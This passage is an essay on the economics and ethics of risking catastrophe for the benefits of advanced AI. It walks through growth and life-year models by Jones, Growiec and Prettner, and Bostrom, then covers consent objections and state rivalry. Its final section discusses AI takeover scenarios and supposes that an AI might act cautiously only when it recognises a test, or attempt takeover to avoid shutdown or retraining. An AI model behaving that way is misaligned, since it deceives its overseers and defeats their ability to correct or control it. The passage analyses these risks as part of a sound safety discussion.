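The figures of 120 and 60,000 are also upper limits, not estimates. The evidence is compatible with a risk of zero, and Kent accepts that most physicists find the theoretical arguments convincing. He argues that the limits drawn from nature were too weak to reassure anyone without those arguments. After he raised this problem, Busza's group withdrew its description of some limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

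Kent suggests a stricter standard, based on British guidance for radioactive waste, which set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of an event that would typically kill about five people. With the same expected number of deaths, the limit for an event that would kill everyone on Earth is about one in 10^15 a year, or one in 10^22 if future lives count. Critics could object that this standard ignores the benefits of research, which might someday save many lives. Kent grants that benefits could justify a risk, but replies that the laboratory had called the risk negligible, and benefits can't make it so.

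Some people involved in the decision preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers, and considered an artificial risk of extinction acceptable if it was smaller than the risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at roughly one in a billion a year. Dar's limit, spread over ten years, is two in a billion a year, which narrowly fails this test. Kent rejects the test anyway, because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one on other people. He recommends that society agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

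## How much catastrophic risk the benefits of advanced AI could justify

The developers of advanced AI can't easily call its risk negligible, as Brookhaven did when defending its collider. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% that AI will end in extinction or a comparable disaster. Other experts' guesses range from zero to almost 100%. If the risk is 10% or more, only the benefits could justify taking it. Economists and philosophers have built models to calculate how much risk the benefits could justify, and the answers range from about 2% to 97%.

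### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones starts with a planner who cares equally about everyone and must decide how long to use a dangerous AI. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of use raises consumption by g, say 10%, and adds a probability δ, say 1%, that everyone dies. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives T years' worth of use, everyone consumes c = c₀e^(gT) forever. Death has a utility of zero, so expected utility is proportional to

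e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the extra risk. The planner therefore stops when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/[u′(c) × c].

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where average consumption is around $40,000 a year and people's choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the planner uses the AI until v(c) rises from 6 to 10.

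How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of CRRA utility. With log utility (γ = 1), v rises only one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years of use and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v rises in proportion to consumption, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ = 3, she stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

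These figures assume the planner can stop using the AI at the best time. If she had to choose between using it for a fixed period and not using it at all, she would accept more risk. With log utility, she would prefer even 94 years of use, with a 61% risk of extinction, to none. But if δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so she never starts using the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

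The log maximiser described earlier refused any risk of an outcome worth zero. Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three risk because the model gives death a finite utility, six units below that of life today. On the logarithmic scale, this makes death as bad as living on 1/400 of present consumption. Jones gets the six units from the value of life, which economists infer from the price people put on small risks to themselves. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so we can use small risks to learn how bad a person thinks her own death would be. But we can't learn from these choices how much better life would be with 55 times the consumption, or how bad she thinks the end of humanity would be.

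The value of a year of life also differs between people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5, and someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13. The poorer person would start using the AI even at δ = 2%, while the richer one would refuse at 1%.

### Longer lives

Jones's other model treats the decision as a single gamble, like the launch choice. With probability δ, the AI kills everyone immediately. Otherwise it speeds up growth and may also reduce mortality. If U₀ is welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare after a successful launch, the break-even risk is 1 − U₀/U₁. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With the AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which economists call a singularity.

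| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so people already have 6 of the 7 units of utility that infinite consumption would give them. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the break-even risk would be one seventh, or 14%. Growth of 2% a year would eventually bring utility close to 7 anyway, which halves the break-even risk to 7.1%.

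Longer lives don't run into this limit, because each added year is worth about as much as the years people already have. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, and a mortality rate of 1% raises the effective rate to 2%. Halving mortality lowers it to 1.5%. If nothing else changed, welfare would rise by a third, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even for a planner who is very cautious about consumption. The extra consumption raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

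### Growth after an AI takeover

Jones treats the danger as a single event that is over as soon as the AI is in use. Growiec and Prettner think it could also come much later. They expect very rapid growth only if AI systems can do all economically valuable work and also take over the main decisions, since slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. They also expect that people could not reverse such a takeover. Let p₁ be the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing, and p₄ that goals which were sound at first go wrong and can't be corrected. The total risk is

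p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. About a third of this comes from systems that were aligned when they took over. For example, an AI might keep pursuing growth after its side effects had become lethal, or stop working when people no longer knew how to live without it.

Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1). With γ = 2 the limit is 1, and someone who consumes ten times the minimum already has a utility of 0.9. Extinction would cost her nine times as much as unlimited wealth could add. If γ is 1 or less, there is no limit, and enough growth can outweigh almost any risk.

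Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would give up a great deal of consumption to prevent extinction, and might prefer to do without such AI if the danger can't be removed. Even a planner with unbounded utility, who might accept the gamble, would give up a remarkable amount to make it safer. We can see why by putting illustrative numbers into their welfare formula. Suppose that people now consume ten times the minimum and discount the future at 2% a year. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover, as they assume, and by 25% with one, which is the middle of the historical range for computing power that they cite. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for the faster growth, and the share of consumption the planner would give up forever to remove a one-off risk of 1%. The results in the table are not their published estimates.

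| γ | Highest one-off risk | Highest risk in every year | Payment to remove a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.43% | 33% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.1% | 57% |

A planner with γ = 2 would give up more than half of all consumption to remove a risk of one in 100, because people growing richer by 25% a year would hardly miss that consumption. With γ = 0.7, the benefits of such growth would be infinite at this discount rate, and the planner would accept any one-off risk below 100%. The results also depend on how much people consume at the start. If they start at 100 times the minimum, the planner with γ = 2 would accept only a one-off risk of less than 0.5%.

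Growiec and Prettner infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety. To support that conclusion, they would also need some evidence that spending more would reduce the risk, and willingness to pay isn't evidence of that. But the amounts in the last column are so large that even a modest chance of success could justify a big programme.

Growiec and Prettner add a caveat about γ, which in their formula determines both how willing people are to save for later and how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. Economists have estimated γ mostly from individual behaviour, and someone who likes steady consumption isn't necessarily cautious about extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity should be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, since reproduction makes up for individual deaths but not for extinction. But a few political leaders and company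 heads will probably make the decision, and they may be much less cautious than most people. The table assumes that γ applies to extinction and is not evidence that it does.

### From 40 years of life to 1,400

Nick Bostrom leaves economic growth aside and counts years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing. If everyone then had the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose that humanity must either launch superintelligence immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, or never build it. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

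(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. The same rule gives a much lower limit if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom therefore compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette.

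The 97% figure comes from a linear utility function for years of life. A square-root function would lower the limit to 1 − √(40/1,400), or 83%. Bostrom uses CRRA utility with γ = 0.26, which gives 93%. (This γ isn't comparable to Jones's, which describes consumption.) He takes the value from studies in which people compared shorter and longer lives. Those studies provide little evidence about lives of 1,400 years, and the participants were considering their own lives, not everyone's.

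Discounting makes a bigger difference than these curves. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 40 expected years are worth about 18, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when the only alternative is never launching.

| Assumption | Linear | γ = 0.26 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 35% | 25% |
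| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | 72% | 61% | 47% |

All of these figures depend on the assumption that death is the worst outcome. If one catastrophe in ten instead brought 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the 97% would fall to 88%. The figures also depend on the assumption that it doesn't matter whether people die together. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would count as better than no launch. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

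### Never or later

Few people who want to delay superintelligence would object to it if it were safe. They want to wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom models this by supposing that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If p₀ is the initial risk, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the rate of progress. People die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Expected life-years are then

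E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. This sum is highest when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At that point, one more year of research would save as many life-years as one more year of waiting would lose. The initial risk doesn't appear in this expression and affects only how long it takes to reach that level.

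| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk is now 20% | Delay if it is now 50% | Delay if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who would accept a 96% risk when the only alternative is never launching should instead wait until the risk falls to 19%, even though the benefit is the same size. If the risk is now 50%, launching immediately gives people an expected 700 more years of life, far more than the 40 they would have without a launch. But waiting nine years raises the expected total to 910. The 97% figure therefore doesn't justify launching at a high risk if people can still reduce that risk.

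For an initial risk of 50% and annual progress of 10%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the delay from nine years to eleven. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to just under seven years, because people are then impatient for the better life to begin. Adding γ = 0.26 raises it to a little over eight, so this much curvature makes only a modest difference for someone who already plans to wait.

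Much depends on r, which nobody knows. In Bostrom's more detailed model, progress is moderate until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, very fast for a few weeks or months while they study the actual system, and slower again once they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If progress doesn't speed up once developers have such a system, the reason for hurrying to build it disappears.

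Bostrom also considers a case where developers can test the system before launch. Suppose its true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk starts at 50%. It falls to about 20% if the system passes the first test and rises to about 80% if it fails. The developers should therefore decide in advance what results would make them launch, rather than choose a launch date. The tests are useful only if those in charge would hold back after a failure.

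Better medicine could make a long delay less harmful. If doctors were about to slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. His main models include no chance of such a breakthrough, although it would bring some of the same benefit as superintelligence without the danger.

Optimal delays are easy to miscalculate. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model and includes a table of optimal pauses. According to a note from August 2025, the code behind the table had found local optima instead of global ones, and with corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases.

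### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. About one in 40 of them dies each year, so each year of delay removes about 2.5% of their combined expected future. If later generations also count, delay removes a much smaller share of the total, because humanity continues despite those deaths.

Suppose that a successful launch would lead to a future so long that nothing before it matters much in comparison. Delay then has a significant cost only if humanity dies out for some other reason in the meantime. If that happens at a rate h per year, the value of launching after t years is proportional to

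e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)),

which is highest when the risk of the launch has fallen to h/(h + r). With an initial risk of 50% and annual progress of 10%, the two views compare as follows.

| Who counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at which to launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| All generations, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
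| All generations, with other extinction risks of 0.01% a year | 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |

Both views are risk neutral and differ only in whose lives they count. Even partial concern for later generations would change how long to wait. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of those generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

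If the alternative is never to launch, counting future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's singularity case, if AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves mortality for every later generation, less discounting raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with γ = 3. Jones lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55% without the AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the longer-lived future about eleven times as valuable. Part of this increase comes from population growth, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. Jones therefore adds a simpler case in which a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The acceptable risk is then 50%, as it is for any permanent doubling of value.

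Jones's result assumes that medicine would never achieve the same improvement without the AI. If medicine would achieve it a century later anyway, the gain from AI would be temporary, and a planner who values the distant future should accept only a small risk to get the improvement sooner.

### What people want and what they have agreed to

Even among people alive today, a single average obscures large differences in how much risk is worth accepting. An 80-year-old with nine years left and a 20-year-old with 60 left would both gain greatly from a successful launch. But if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, under Bostrom's formula the older person should launch once the risk is down to 51%, while the younger one should wait until it is 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the older person would launch immediately and the younger one would wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues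 that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that life-years leave out most of what people care about. He says he cares about future generations, so a calculation restricted to existing people's own welfare doesn't represent even existing people. He imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he doubts that the answer would be 95%, 20% or even 1%.

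He has no survey to support this guess. By the break-even formula, someone who values her own years linearly and still refuses a 1% risk must consider the catastrophe at least as bad as losing about 135,000 years of her own life, on top of the 40 she has left. That would be absurd if only her own death were at stake, but much less so if she is thinking of her children, everyone else and everything people have made. She might also refuse because she doubts that superintelligence would give her 1,400 years, or because she doesn't want them.

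In replies to critics, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, worth analysing separately, as he did with the interests of future generations in earlier work. He also points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. He argues that people who want to delay advanced AI for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by people who want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. He says the wish for humanity to continue should be analysed separately.

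That last reply is the weakest. A wish for humanity to survive is a preference of existing people, so any analysis that took their preferences seriously would count it. Government budgets are also poor evidence, because a person can care little about making the distant future richer but a great deal about whether anyone lives in it. Bostrom can reasonably study one consideration at a time, and he says that his paper doesn't by itself support any policy. But a reader who takes the surgery analogy as advice ignores the considerations that Bostrom set aside.

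The analogy also raises the question of consent. A surgeon risks the life of a patient who has agreed to the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life. In a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström insisted on informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

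Even if launching advanced AI were the best gamble for every person, it could still be wrong for a few people to take it on everyone's behalf. This objection doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. A majority vote would only partly solve the problem, because people who voted against the launch would face the same danger. Dying people who want an early launch could also complain that nobody asked them about the delay. But most people think it is worse to expose others to a new danger without their agreement than to withhold a risky cure from those who want it.

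### Rival states

All these models have a single decision-maker, but competition between states can make everyone take a larger risk than any of them wants. Suppose two states can each launch now at a 30% risk of catastrophe or wait five years for the risk to fall to 10%. Catastrophe is worth 0 to both. After a success, the state that launched first gets 10 and the other gets 5, and if both choose the same time, each is equally likely to be first. If both wait, each can expect 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, but a state that launches while the other waits can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. If its rival launches, a state can expect 5.25 by launching too and 3.5 by waiting. Two risk-neutral states therefore both launch now, and each can expect 5.25. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 5, neither would gain by breaking an agreement to wait. Caution can also remove the gain from breaking an agreement. With square-root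 utility and the original values, waiting is worth 2.43 to each state if both wait, and launching alone is worth only 2.21. But each would still launch if it expected the other to, so caution alone doesn't ensure that they agree to wait. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might both suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes.

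### AI systems that avoid risk

A 2026 proposal is to train AI systems themselves to be risk averse about resources such as money and computing power, in case they turn out to have goals that their developers didn't intend. For example, a system might have a 10% chance of seizing the world's resources and otherwise end up with nothing. If its utility is linear in resources, only an offer of more than a tenth of everything would persuade it not to try. But if its utility is 1 − e^(−x), where x is its resources in some small unit, a certain payment of one unit has a utility of 0.63, so the system would prefer it to any chance of takeover below 63%, however much it could seize. A payment of three units raises that threshold to 95%. People could then afford to pay such a system to cooperate or to reveal its real aims.

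This is the cautious exponential that seemed absurd as a guide to saving lives, but its extreme caution would be useful in an AI system whose goals might favor taking over.

Developers may not be able to make an AI system risk-averse about resources. They can safely test it only with small stakes, which reveal little about its attitude to large ones. A system that reliably turned down risky bets of a few thousand dollars might still gamble for the whole world. It might also recognise the tests and behave cautiously only during them. And if its ultimate goal isn't a resource, caution about resources may not restrain it.

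Risk aversion also protects people only if the system considers cooperation the safe option. If it thinks there is just a 5% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it one unit, cooperation is worth about 0.03 to it, which is less than the value of a 4% chance of takeover. A system that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it could also see a takeover attempt as the safer choice. The proposal therefore depends on credible promises as well as training.

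Caution could also make AI systems worse at their work. For example, a hospital whose AI adviser avoided every gamble would save fewer patients. To avoid this, developers would have to make a system cautious about what it gains for itself but risk-neutral about the results it achieves for others, and keep the two attitudes separate in situations its training never covered.
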